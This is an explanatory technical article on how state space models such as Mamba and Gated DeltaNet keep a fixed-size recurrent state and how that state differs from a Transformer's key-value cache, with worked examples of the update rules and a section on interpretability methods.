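# The recurrent state of state space models and how it differs from Transformer representations

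## Two ways to keep the past: a cache of tokens and a recurrent state

State space models are neural networks that process a sequence one element at a time, updating a set of numbers called the recurrent state, whose size stays the same however long the sequence is. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the best-known family of these models as an alternative to the Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. The paper reported that a Mamba model with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) outperformed Transformers of the same size on language modelling and matched Transformers twice as large. Mamba-2 followed in 2024 and Mamba-3 in 2026. The term "state space model" is older than this family and also covers Kalman filters in control engineering and hidden Markov models in statistics, but in work on language models it usually means Mamba and its close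 relatives.

A Transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier piece of text, so the collection grows as the text does. A Mamba model combines everything it has read into a single recurrent state. This difference affects speed and memory, and it also matters for understanding what a model is keeping track of. A researcher can locate a Transformer's record of the tenth word, for example, but no part of a recurrent state belongs only to that word.

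### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a large body of text. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats.

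The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The starting vector comes from a lookup table. Each layer in turn computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and both architectures have one. It is 2,560 numbers wide in the mid-sized models used as examples below. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

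A model has one residual stream vector per token, so it needs a way to carry information across positions, for example to connect a pronoun to a name three sentences earlier. The Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* describes a Transformer as alternating between operations on single tokens and attention layers that mix tokens together. A Mamba model mixes tokens by recurrence instead.

### Attention and the key-value cache

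An attention layer computes three further vectors from each token's residual stream vector: a query, a key and a value. The query works as a search term, the key as the label that a search can match, and the value as the content that a match delivers. For the current token, with query q, the layer takes the dot product of q with the key kᵢ of every token i up to and including the current one. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

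weightᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in the query. Because of the exponential, a key that matches much better than the rest gets nearly all the weight, so the output is close to a copy of that token's value. In practice, a layer runs many of these searches in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

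Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the key and value of a past token never change. A program can compute them once and save them in a key-value cache. It discards old queries because they are not used again. Gu and Dao write that attention is both effective and inefficient because it "explicitly does not compress context at ..." Every new token adds an entry to the cache in every attention layer, and the model must compare each later token's query with all of these entries. The work per token therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the work for a whole text grows with the square of its length.

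### A layer that keeps a fixed-size state

A recurrent layer keeps a single state rather than a list it can search. When a token arrives, the layer shrinks the values in its state, adds a contribution computed from the new token, and uses the result to produce an output. The updated state replaces the old one. A Mamba layer expands the residual stream vector to twice its width, which gives 5,120 channels in a model of width 2,560. Its state is a grid with N numbers for each channel, where N is the state size.

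A state space layer does the same amount of computation for the ten-thousandth token as for the tenth. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), the Mamba-2 paper, compares this with attention for a text of T tokens. Attention has a state that scales with T and does work proportional to T × N for each generated token. A state space layer has a state that scales with N and does work proportional to N² per token.

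That description treats the key-value cache as a state too, but one that grows, which is the view Gu prefers. In Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a post adapted from his talks, he argues that any model generating text from left to right holds some state between steps, and that what the state contains is the best guide to how the architectures differ. He likens Transformers to databases that file every observation for later reference, and state space models to brains with finite memories that are always on. He calls the analogy a bit superficial, but it does capture that the cache grows while the recurrent state stays the same size.

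### One short sentence through both designs

Take the sentence "Mara left the lamp in the attic" and suppose that each of its seven words is one token.

In a Transformer, each attention layer computes and saves a key and a value for each token. After "Mara left the lamp in the attic", each layer's cache has seven entries in order, including a separate one for each "the". Above the bottom layer, the key and value for "attic" can reflect the fact that a lamp is there, because the residual stream vector they are computed from includes information that earlier attention layers brought over from the first six words. The entry for "lamp" cannot contain information about the attic, because the model computed it before "attic" arrived. If the text goes on with "The lamp is in the", the last token's query can match the entry for "attic" directly and retrieve its value. This could work just as well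 after another thousand tokens, as long as the cache still held the entry and the query still matched it.

A Mamba layer normally starts from a state of zeros. When it reads "Mara left the lamp in the attic", "Mara" adds the first contribution. At "left", the layer shrinks that contribution and adds a second in the same coordinates. After "attic", the state is one grid of numbers, the sum of seven contributions, each shrunk by every later step. Both occurrences of "the" are in this grid, and nothing marks which part came from "lamp". The six earlier versions of the state are gone because, as *LinearKV* (2026) points out, a recurrent layer needs only its final state to continue a text. When "The lamp is in the" follows, the layer must extract information about the attic from this sum. If that information has faded too far or later words have overwritten it, the layer has no other copy.

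As a small exception, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 layers also hold a short buffer of their most recent inputs, for a filter that mixes each token with the three before it. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024), a study of how Mamba-2 behaves on long inputs, argues that this filter carries much less context than the recurrent state.

### How large the two stores are

For a sentence as short as seven words, the recurrent state is much larger than the cache.

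Three models with nearly equal parameter counts allow a fair comparison. Pythia-2.8B, a Transformer from the research group EleutherAI, has 32 layers and a width of 2,560, according to the *pythia 6.9b* model card, which covers the whole Pythia series. Each layer caches a key and a value for each token, each containing 2,560 numbers across all heads. The cache therefore grows by 2 × 2,560 × 32 = 163,840 numbers per token.

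Mamba-2 2.7B has the same width but twice as many layers, 64. According to the documentation of the Mamba code, state-spaces' *Mamba*, it takes two Mamba blocks to replace one Transformer layer, which consists of an attention block and a block that processes each token separately. With 5,120 channels and N = 128, each layer's state has 655,360 numbers, for a total of 41,943,040 across the model. Mamba-1 2.8B has the same number of layers and channels but N = 16, so its state has 81,920 numbers per layer and 5,242,880 in total.

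The result depends heavily on N, the state size. *Transformers are SSMs* gives only constants "around 64 or 128" for Mamba-2. *Stuffed Mamba*, which used the released models, gives 128 for Mamba-2 and 16 for Mamba-1. Two configuration files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, match these values. The file for a Mamba-2 model of these dimensions lists 64 layers, 80 heads of 64 channels and a state size of 128. The file for a Mamba-1 model of the same shape, which a different group trained, lists a state size of 16.

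| | Pythia-2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B | Mamba-1 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,560 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Numbers stored per layer | 5,120 for each token | 655,360 | 81,920 |
| Numbers stored in the whole model | 163,840 for each token | 41.9 million | 5.2 million |
| After 7 tokens | 1.1 million | 41.9 million | 5.2 million |
| After 2,048 tokens | 335.5 million | 41.9 million | 5.2 million |

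The recurrent state of Mamba-2 2.7B is as large as Pythia's cache after 256 tokens, and the state of Mamba-1 2.8B is as large as that cache after 32 tokens. These figures do not depend on the width of the models. An attention layer of width w caches 2w numbers per token, and a Mamba layer of the same width holds 2w × N numbers, where N is the state size, so the state of one Mamba layer is as large as one attention layer's cache after N tokens. The Mamba models have twice as many layers as Pythia, so their full state is as large as Pythia's cache after 2N tokens.

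Many newer Transformers use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value. This makes each cache entry smaller, so the text must be longer before the cache matches the size of a recurrent state. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, notes that recurrent designs can often have the larger state at short lengths. It lists 20 megabytes for its Mamba model and 4 kilobytes per token for a Llama 3 Transformer with its cache compressed tenfold. At those sizes, the cache becomes as large as the Mamba state at about 5,000 tokens.

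Counts like these measure capacity, which a model may use well or badly. A state with 256 tokens' worth of numbers could in principle hold the gist of a novel, or waste most of its capacity on the last paragraph. Gu and Dao write that a recurrent model's effectiveness depends on how well its state has compressed the context.

### Two places to look, and one name for both

A Mamba model has two kinds of internal activation to examine. The residual stream has one vector per token at each layer, and the recurrent state is a single store per layer for the whole text so far. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, call them "two simultaneous observation points" and caution against thinking of them as rival memory systems, since each layer reads from the residual stream to update its state and adds what it extracts from the state back into the stream. If processing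 the current token doesn't require a fact, the state can hold that fact while the token's vector shows no sign of it.

A Transformer also has a second store, its cache, but the cache is less independent of the residual stream. Each cached key and value is a fixed transformation of a single token's residual stream vector, so a researcher who examines those vectors token by token already sees the source of everything in the cache. The recurrent state has no single source vector. It is also much larger than the residual stream vector. In Mamba-2 2.7B, each layer's state holds 655,360 numbers, while the residual stream vector holds 2,560. Most large deployed models with recurrent layers are hybrids, which put a few attention layers among many recurrent ones and so have both a cache and a recurrent state.

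The term "hidden state" obscures this distinction because it has two meanings. Gu and Dao use "total hidden state" to mean the recurrent state, and *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "hidden state" in the same way. In work on Transformers, the phrase commonly refers to the residual stream vector. Software tends to follow the Transformer usage, even for Mamba models. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the Mamba-2 code has the setting hidden_size for the width of the residual stream and ssm_state_size for N. A report that someone "decoded the hidden state" of a Mamba model can therefore refer to either store, so readers have to check which.

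### Four tools for reading activations

Much of the evidence about what these models track comes from four methods that researchers first developed or refined on other kinds of networks.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some fact from a model's activations. To test whether a model's activations encode where the lamp is, a researcher would run the model on many sentences that place lamps in attics and cellars, record an activation from each run, and fit one weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum separates the two cases. If the probe also works on sentences it wasn't fitted to, the activation contains the information in an easily readable form. A probe of a full recurrent state needs extra care, because with hundreds of thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples it can fit almost any labels by chance.

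A lens translates an activation into words. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix directly to the residual stream vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The top-scoring words indicate what the model is disposed to output at that stage. This works only to the extent that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch by training a small translation for each layer. The Jacobian lens derives its translation from the model itself by averaging, over many texts, how a slight change in the activation would change the final residual stream. This method also works for the recurrent state, which has the wrong shape for the output matrix, and Wang and Reid used it to build lenses for that state.

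Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a particular fact to look for. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In a sparse autoencoder, that layer is much wider than the input, often by a factor of ten or more, and training penalises the network for having more than a few units active at once. Researchers hope that each unit, or feature, will represent one recognisable thing, such as a mention of furniture or text in French. They then name the features by looking at the passages that activate them most, which takes a good deal of judgement.

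These three methods show what an observer can read from an activation, which may differ from what the model uses. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) repeats this caution from earlier work and applies it to Mamba. Activation patching tests what the model uses by changing the activation. The researcher runs the model on "Mara left the lamp in the attic. The lamp is in the" and again with "cellar" in place of "attic", then copies one internal value from the first run into the second. If the prediction moves from "cellar" towards "attic", the copied value has a causal effect on the answer. In a Transformer, that value can be one token's entry in one layer's cache. In a Mamba model, copying a layer's recurrent state replaces that layer's record of all the text so far, so the researcher must find which part of the state to copy to isolate the information about the attic.

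## How a state space layer writes, fades and reads its state

To find which part of a recurrent state holds the lamp's location, a researcher needs to know how the layer put it there. The update rule descends from a standard model in control engineering, which describes a system that changes continuously over time:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

The input x(t) is a single number. The state h(t) is a list of N numbers, and h′(t) is the rate at which they are changing. The matrix A controls the decay, or how the state changes when no input arrives. B controls the write, or how strongly the input affects each number in the state. C controls the read, or how those numbers combine into the output y(t). A layer runs one such system for each channel.

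In the smallest case, N = 1 and A = −1. Without input the equation becomes h′ = −h, so the state shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. About 37% (e⁻¹) of the state remains after one unit of time, and about 14% (e⁻²) remains after two.

### From continuous time to one step per token

Text arrives one token at a time, so the layer gives each token a step length, Δ, and works out how the state changes over that step. For the old state the answer is exact: it gets multiplied by exp(ΔA). For the input the layer needs an approximation, because nothing defines x between one token and the next. The simplest one multiplies the current input by the length of the step. This gives the recurrence of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2:

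h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

The subscripts on Δ, B and C mean that they can differ from token to token, which was not true of the earliest designs.

In the Mamba-1 paper, Gu and Dao give a slightly different formula for the write, the zero-order hold, which treats the input as constant over the step. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code uses the simpler version above, which had no theoretical justification until they derived one and named the method "exponential-Euler". The two formulas nearly agree for short steps. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.1, the zero-order hold multiplies the input by 0.095 and the code multiplies it by 0.1. At Δ = 2 the factors are 0.86 and 2, so anyone who reconstructs a strong write from the published formula will get the wrong size.

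### HiPPO and S4: a fixed rule for every input

Modern state space layers began with the question of how to choose A and B so that the state summarises all the input so far. *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) treats this as curve fitting. It takes the input up to time t as a curve, weights each past moment by how much it should matter, and finds the polynomial of degree less than N that best fits the curve under that weighting. The state is the list of the polynomial's N coefficients. With N = 3, for example, the state holds the level, slope and curvature of the best-fitting parabola.

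The best fit changes whenever new input arrives, but refitting each time would require storing the whole past. Gu and colleagues proved that, for several weightings of the past, the coefficients follow a linear equation of the form above, so the layer can compute the new coefficients from the old ones and the new input. Each weighting has its own A and B. One weights a recent window equally, another fades the past exponentially, and a third weights the entire history equally and makes smaller updates as that history grows. With the exponential weighting and N = 1, the update reduces to a running average, h ← (1 − Δ)h + Δx, which has the same form as the gated update in older recurrent networks.

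*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) turned this into a practical neural network layer called S4. In an earlier layer, replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix had raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on a task where the network reads images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. S4 also starts with the HiPPO matrix, but computes with it more efficiently.

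Training sets A, B, C and Δ in S4, and they then stay the same for every element of every input. Unrolling the recurrence shows what this implies. Writing Ā and B̄ for the versions of A and B after the conversion to steps,

y_t = C B̄ x_t + C Ā B̄ x_{t−1} + C Ā² B̄ x_{t−2} + …

The weight on an earlier input depends only on how long ago it arrived. A program can therefore compute all the outputs at once as a convolution, a fixed filter that slides along the sequence, which makes training fast. But the layer cannot keep "attic" and discard "the", because it gives both words the same weight at the same distance.

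Gu and colleagues also proved that, for any invertible matrix V, the system (V⁻¹AV, V⁻¹B, CV) produces exactly the same outputs as (A, B, C), while its state holds different numbers. Someone inspecting the state number by number therefore can't tell from the layer's behaviour alone what each number means.

### Mamba-1: a gate computed from the token

Mamba-1 made the write, the decay and the read depend on the input. Gu and Dao motivated the change with an artificial task called selective copying, in which a model must reproduce a few tokens scattered at random among filler tokens. A network with S4 layers reached 18.3% accuracy. Replacing them with layers that compute Δ, B and C from the current token raised this to 97.0%. Inside the full Mamba block, which has additional gating, the same replacement raised accuracy from 56.4% to 99.8%. The block's other gates act on one token at a time,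 so they cannot compensate for a layer that applies the same write, decay and read to every token.

The layer computes B_t and C_t by multiplying the current input vector by learned matrices. It computes the selection gate Δ by multiplying the input in the same way to get z, then applying the softplus function, Δ = ln(1 + eᶻ), which keeps Δ positive. A is a learned constant, but the decay exp(Δ_t A) still varies with the token because Δ does. Gu and Dao expected that making A depend on the token too would perform about the same. Mamba-3 later made A depend on the token, and Lahoti and colleagues found similar performance either way.

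Mamba-1 also simplifies A to a diagonal matrix with negative entries. Each coordinate of the state then shrinks by its own factor between 0 and 1 and does not mix with the others.

The word "gate" is exact in the smallest case. With N = 1, A = −1, B = 1 and the zero-order hold, Gu and Dao proved that the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

where g is the sigmoid of z, a number between 0 and 1. The derivation takes one line: exp(−Δ) = 1/(1 + eᶻ), which is one minus the sigmoid. When g is near 0, the layer ignores the token and keeps its state. When g is near 1, it discards the state and starts again from the current token, which is useful where one document ends and an unrelated one begins.

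The gate is computed from the current token's residual stream vector, which above the bottom layer already carries context from lower layers. The gate for "attic" can therefore differ between a sentence about a lamp and one about a roof. But the gate does not depend on the layer's own previous state, so a Mamba layer cannot adjust it according to what the layer has already stored. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) identifies this independence from the previous state as the difference from the forget gates of older recurrent networks, and as the property that lets a program process all positions of a training text in parallel.

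### What survives ten filler words

Suppose a layer with A = −1 processes "Mara left the lamp in the attic", with Δ = 2 at "attic". Ten filler words follow, which share their own value of Δ. Each multiplies the state by exp(−Δ), so together they multiply the contribution from "attic" by exp(−10Δ). The table uses the write rule from the released code, which gives "attic" a starting strength of 2.

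| After ten fillers | Δ = 0.1 for each filler | Δ = 0.01 for each filler |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the "attic" contribution that survives | 37% | 90% |
| Its remaining strength | 0.74 | 1.81 |
| Combined strength of the fillers, if all write in one direction | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Share of the state from before "attic" that survives | 5% | 12% |

At Δ = 0.1, the fillers fade the stored word to about a third and add nearly as much material of their own, while at Δ = 0.01 they do little of either. The decay depends only on the sum of the Δ values, so ten fillers at 0.1 fade the state exactly as much as one word at 1.0. Even small Δ values add up over long texts. At Δ = 0.01, half of a contribution is gone after 69 tokens, and keeping half of it for 2,000 tokens requires an average Δ of about 0.00035.

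The layer uses one gate for both writing and erasing, which explains the last row of the table. The large Δ that stored "attic" strongly also multiplied everything already in the state by 0.14, including anything stored for "Mara" and "lamp".

This coupling is only partial, because the size of a write also depends on B and x. A layer can store a token strongly at a small Δ if B is large. Different parts of the state also fade at different rates. Where A is −0.01, the same gate of 2 keeps 98% of the old state. In Mamba-1, the 16 coordinates of each channel start with A at −1, −2 and so on to −16, and the gates start between 0.001 and 0.1, before training adjusts both. At these starting values, the slowest coordinates take 693 tokens to lose half their content, and the fastest take less than one.

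A state space layer sets the gate for "Mara" when it reads "Mara", and no later word can revise it. A Transformer weighs its entry for "Mara" against the others only when it reaches the question of who left the lamp. The state space layer has to do much of this weighing in advance, using gates that training has tuned to what is usually useful later.

### Mamba-2: the state as a sum of outer products

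In Mamba-1, every coordinate of every channel has its own decay rate. In a model of width 2,560, each layer therefore uses 81,920 decay factors per token, all derived from 5,120 gates. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and gives each head a single Δ and a single number for A. A Mamba-2 layer of the same width has 80 heads, so it uses 80 decay factors per token. *Transformers are SSMs* describes this as giving up a little expressive power for speed. The simpler decay lets the hardware do most of the training computation as matrix multiplication, which makes the core operation two to eight times faster and allows a much larger N.

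Since all the channels in a head share Δ, A and B, their states fit together into one matrix H with N rows and one column per channel. Writing α_t for exp(Δ_t A) and x_t for the vector of the head's inputs,

H_t = α_t H_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_tᵀ

y_t = H_tᵀ C_t

The product B_t x_tᵀ is an outer product, a grid in which each entry is one number from B_t times one number from x_t. Every token adds one such grid. Unrolled from an empty start, the state is

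H_t = Σ_s (α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t) Δ_s B_s x_sᵀ

so each earlier token s contributes its own outer product, shrunk by every decay factor since. Reading with C_t returns a sum of the stored vectors x_s, each weighted by its surviving strength and by the dot product of B_s with C_t. In effect B_s is the address at which the head stores x_s, and C_t is the address at which it looks. The resemblance to attention's keys and queries is real, though incomplete.

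A head's state keeps two tokens separate when their write addresses B don't overlap, and mixes them when they do. For example, consider a head whose state H has two rows and two channels, with every decay factor and gate set to 1 for simplicity. A token with B = (1, 0) and x = (3, 5) puts 3 and 5 in the top row of H and nothing in the bottom row. If the next token has B = (0, 1) and x = (2, −1), it writes only to the bottom row, so reading with C = (1, 0) still returns exactly (3, 5). If the next token instead has B = (0.6, 0.8), it adds 0.6 × (2, −1) to the top row, and the same read returns (4.2, 4.4), with nothing in H to indicate that this is a mixture.

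Only N addresses can be at right angles to one another, so a head with N = 128 can hold at most 128 vectors without mixing them. Yang and colleagues note that collisions are inevitable beyond that limit.

In Mamba-1, each coordinate of the state has its own decay rate and therefore its own timescale. In Mamba-2, all N rows of a head's state H decay together, so the decay no longer distinguishes one row from another, and a stored fact could just as naturally lie along a direction that combines many rows as in a single row. Individual rows are still somewhat special, because Mamba-2 applies a nonlinear function to each entry of B and C separately.

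### The short convolution and the output gate

The recurrence is one step in a larger block. A Mamba-1 block processes each token as follows.

1. Two learned matrices turn the residual stream vector, of width 2,560, into a main vector and a gate vector, each with 5,120 numbers.
2. The short convolution replaces each number in the main vector with a learned weighted sum of that channel's values at the current token and the three before it. A smooth nonlinear function called SiLU follows.
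3. The layer computes Δ, B and C from the result.
4. It updates the recurrent state and reads out y.
5. It passes the gate vector through SiLU and multiplies y by it, number by number. This is the output gate.
6. A final matrix shrinks the product back to 2,560 numbers, and the block adds them to the residual stream.

Mamba-2, introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*, computes Δ, B and C earlier than Mamba does, at the start of the layer together with the main vector. It also adds a normalization step after the output gate, because larger models were otherwise unstable in training.

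Because of the short convolution, even the bottom layer writes a blend of neighbouring tokens into its state. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how Mamba learns simple random sequences, calls this a "local memory" that the layer has before it updates its state. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that, in a simplified model, the convolution lets the layer store a value together with the key just before it in recall tasks.

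The output gate scales what the layer reads from its state and does not change the state itself. When a channel's gate is near zero, that channel adds almost nothing to the residual stream at that token, whatever the state contains. The same content can still reach the residual stream at the next token if the gate is larger there.

### Mamba-3: rotation, a two-token write and several inputs

Mamba-3, from March 2026, keeps one decay number per head and changes three other parts of the update. One is the approximation behind the write. Where Mamba-2 uses only the input at the end of each step, Lahoti and colleagues combine the inputs at both ends:

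h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t B_{t−1} x_{t−1} + λ_t Δ_t B_t x_t

The layer computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When λ_t = 1, the middle term vanishes and the write is the same as in Mamba-2. When λ_t is lower, the layer writes part of the previous token's contribution again, which amounts to a convolution over two tokens inside the recurrence.

The new write does some of the same work as the short convolution, which Mamba-3 drops. Lahoti and colleagues tested this change on models with 440 million parameters, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. Without the new write or the constant terms that Mamba-3 adds to B and C, perplexity was 16.68. The new write alone lowered it to 16.49, and adding the constants lowered it further to 15.72. Putting the short convolution back gave a slightly worse 15.85, so it was no longer needed.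 Most of the improvement came with the added constants.

Mamba-3 also rotates its state. At each token, it treats the N coordinates as pairs, shrinks each pair and turns it by an angle that depends on that token. Rotation can carry a value to its opposite and back, which is necessary for tracking whether a count is odd or even, whereas positive decay factors can only shrink the value. In practice, the program gets the same result by leaving the stored state unrotated and rotating B and C by the total angle so far. Where the state stores a word such as "attic" therefore depends on the tokens before it, so a search for a fixed direction that means "attic" has to account for the rotation.

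The third change, which is optional, lets each token write more to the state. When a state space layer generates text, its speed is limited by moving the state in and out of memory. Lahoti and colleagues estimate that the layer performs about 2.5 arithmetic operations per byte moved, while an Nvidia H100 chip can sustain about 295 in matrix multiplication. They use the idle capacity by giving each token several input vectors and several addresses. With four of each, as in their experiments, a token adds the sum of four outer products to the state, whose size doesn't change. At 1.5 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on standard language tasks from 56.4% to 57.6%. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduced an earlier, related idea, replacing S4's many single-input systems with one system that takes many inputs.

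### The delta rule: remove the old value before writing

All the Mamba updates so far write by adding to the state. *KDA+* (2026) notes that a purely additive write does not revise what the state already holds under the incoming key. Suppose a text places the lamp in the attic and later says that Mara moved it to the cellar. If the layer stores both places at the address for "lamp", a read returns a blend of attic and cellar. The layer can fade the attic only by fading everything else in the head equally.

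The delta rule does. It came to recurrent language models through work on linear attention, a simplified form of attention that also runs as a recurrence over a matrix, and this literature calls the address k (for key), the stored vector v (for value) and the reading vector q (for query). They correspond to B, x and C. The layer first looks up what the state returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Gated DeltaNet, from Yang and colleagues, combines this with a Mamba-style decay. In the form that *PACE* (2026) uses, the update is

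H_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) H_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k_t has length 1 and β_t is a write strength between 0 and 1, computed from the token. The factor in brackets removes a share β of whatever the state holds at address k, and the last term puts the same share of the new value there. At β = 1 the new value replaces the old one. At β = 0 the layer writes nothing and only the decay acts.

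In the small example above, the state held (3, 5) at the address (1, 0). Adding (2, −1) at the same address makes a read there return (5, 4), while the delta rule with β = 1 and no decay makes it return (2, −1). This correction is exact only at the address the layer writes to. If the layer instead uses the delta rule to write (2, −1) at the overlapping address (0.6, 0.8), a read there returns (2, −1), but a read at (1, 0) returns (3.12, 2.6) rather than (3, 5).

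Many current models use this update. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) lists Qwen3.5 among models with Gated DeltaNet layers, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention. Like state space models, these layers keep a fixed-size matrix per head as their state, though they did not begin as state space models.

Yang and colleagues tested what decay and correction each contribute. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, then gave them a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must retrieve a value hidden with its key in a long text. DeltaNet has only the correction, Mamba-2 has only decay, and Gated DeltaNet has both. The table gives accuracy in texts of about 4,000 tokens.

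| | Pass key in repetitive text | Number in real essays | Long random identifier in real essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 65.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

The model that never fades its state did best in repetitive text, where there is little else to store. It did badly in essays, and the researchers attribute this to old material it cannot clear. All three models often failed to retrieve the long identifiers, Mamba-2 most often. These results fit the mechanism well, but the scores don't measure what the states contained. Gated DeltaNet's advantage over Mamba-2 was also much smaller on practical retrieval tasks, such as extracting facts from web pages, where Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, Mamba-2 29.8% and a Transformer 37.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to small models repeating themselves, which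 the update rule does little to prevent.

The correction also changes what each token writes. *PACE* rearranges the update to show that each token still adds a single outer product, k_t u_tᵀ, where u_t is β_t times the part of v_t that the faded state does not already return for k_t. A token's contribution in a Gated DeltaNet head therefore depends on the whole state at that moment, whereas in a Mamba-2 head it depends on the token's own input and gate. If the text repeats a fact, the second mention may add almost nothing to the Gated DeltaNet state. Later tokens can also remove part of an earlier contribution by writing to a similar key, as well as fading it.

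Mamba's Δ controls both fading and writing. Gated DeltaNet separates the two, but it uses the same β to set how much of the old value the layer removes and how much of the new one it writes (*SWGDN*, 2026). Later designs divide the controls further. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes these designs in a common notation, which makes them easy to compare.

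| | Fading the whole state | Removing the old value at a key | Writing the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | One factor per head, set by Δ | None | The same Δ |
| DeltaNet | None | One number, β | The same β |
| Gated DeltaNet | One factor per head | One number, β | The same β |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One factor per key coordinate | One number, β | The same β |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | One factor per key coordinate | One number per key coordinate | One number per value coordinate |

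Each of the last three designs contains the one above it as a special case, so a design with finer controls can do everything a coarser one can. Finer controls don't guarantee a better model after training, however. When Cerruti and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter versions on 15 billion tokens, Kimi Delta Attention, which has a single β, had a lower prediction error than Gated DeltaNet-2 and the other designs.

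## A state space layer rewritten as attention, and where the match ends

What a Mamba-2 head reads from its state is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and an attention layer's output has the same form. For the Mamba-2 head, the sum is

y_t = Σ_{s ≤ t} w_{ts} x_s

w_{ts} = C_t · (α_{s+1} ⋯ α_t) B_s

Here x_s includes the gate factor Δ_s to keep the formula short. Each weight is C_t · B_s, the match between the read and write addresses, multiplied by the share of token s's contribution that remains at token t.

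*Transformers are SSMs* arranges these weights in a matrix with one row per output and one column per input:

Y = (L ∘ CBᵀ) X

Row t of C, B and X holds the vector for token t, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. CBᵀ contains the dot product of each row of C with each row of B. The mask L contains the products of decays, with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it because no token can read from a later one. C corresponds to the queries, B to the keys and X to the values. If every decay equals 1, the formula reduces to linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues had already rewritten as a recurrence in 2020.

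### Three tokens worked through

Take a head with N = 2 and a single channel, reading "lamp", "in" and "attic".

| Token | Write address B | Read address C | Decay α | Input x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | – | 2 |
| "in" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.9 | 4 |
| "attic" | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

When the head reads at "attic", the dot product with the address for "lamp" is 1, and the decays since then multiply to 0.9 × 0.5, so the weight is 0.45. The full matrix is:

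| Output at | Weight on "lamp" | Weight on "in" | Weight on "attic" | Sum of weights | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "in" | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| "attic" | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The recurrence gives the same outputs without forming the matrix. Its state is (2, 0) after "lamp", (1.8, 4) after "in" and (1.5, 2.8) after "attic". The dot product of the last state with (1, −0.5) gives the output 0.1.

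*Transformers are SSMs* calls this equivalence state space duality, because two algorithms compute the same function. The recurrence takes less computation on long texts, but the matrix form suits graphics chips better, so Mamba-2's training code uses both. It cuts the text into chunks, uses the matrix form within each chunk, and passes only the recurrent state from one chunk to the next. This becomes faster than a heavily optimised version of softmax attention at about 2,000 tokens and is six times faster at 16,000.

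### Which layers have this form

A Mamba-2 head needs only one mask because it has a single decay per token. *On Structured State-Space Duality* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a layer with a separate decay for each of N state coordinates, such as Mamba-1, can be written as a sum of N attention-like matrices, each with its own mask.

They also show that, if no decay is exactly zero, the decays can move out of the masks and into the vectors. This means multiplying each C by the product of the decays up to its token, and dividing each B by the same product for its own token. The mask is then all ones, but each key depends on the whole text before it. This method is also impractical over long texts: with a decay of 0.9 per token, the divisor after 1,000 tokens is about 10⁻⁴⁶, too small for a standard 32-bit number.

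Some layers have no single-mask form. Hu and colleagues consider a layer that passes every token through unchanged and, at the last token, also adds the first one. Two coordinates can do this if one keeps the first token without decay and the other resets at every step. A single mask can't do it over a long text because it would have to preserve the first token while erasing all the others.

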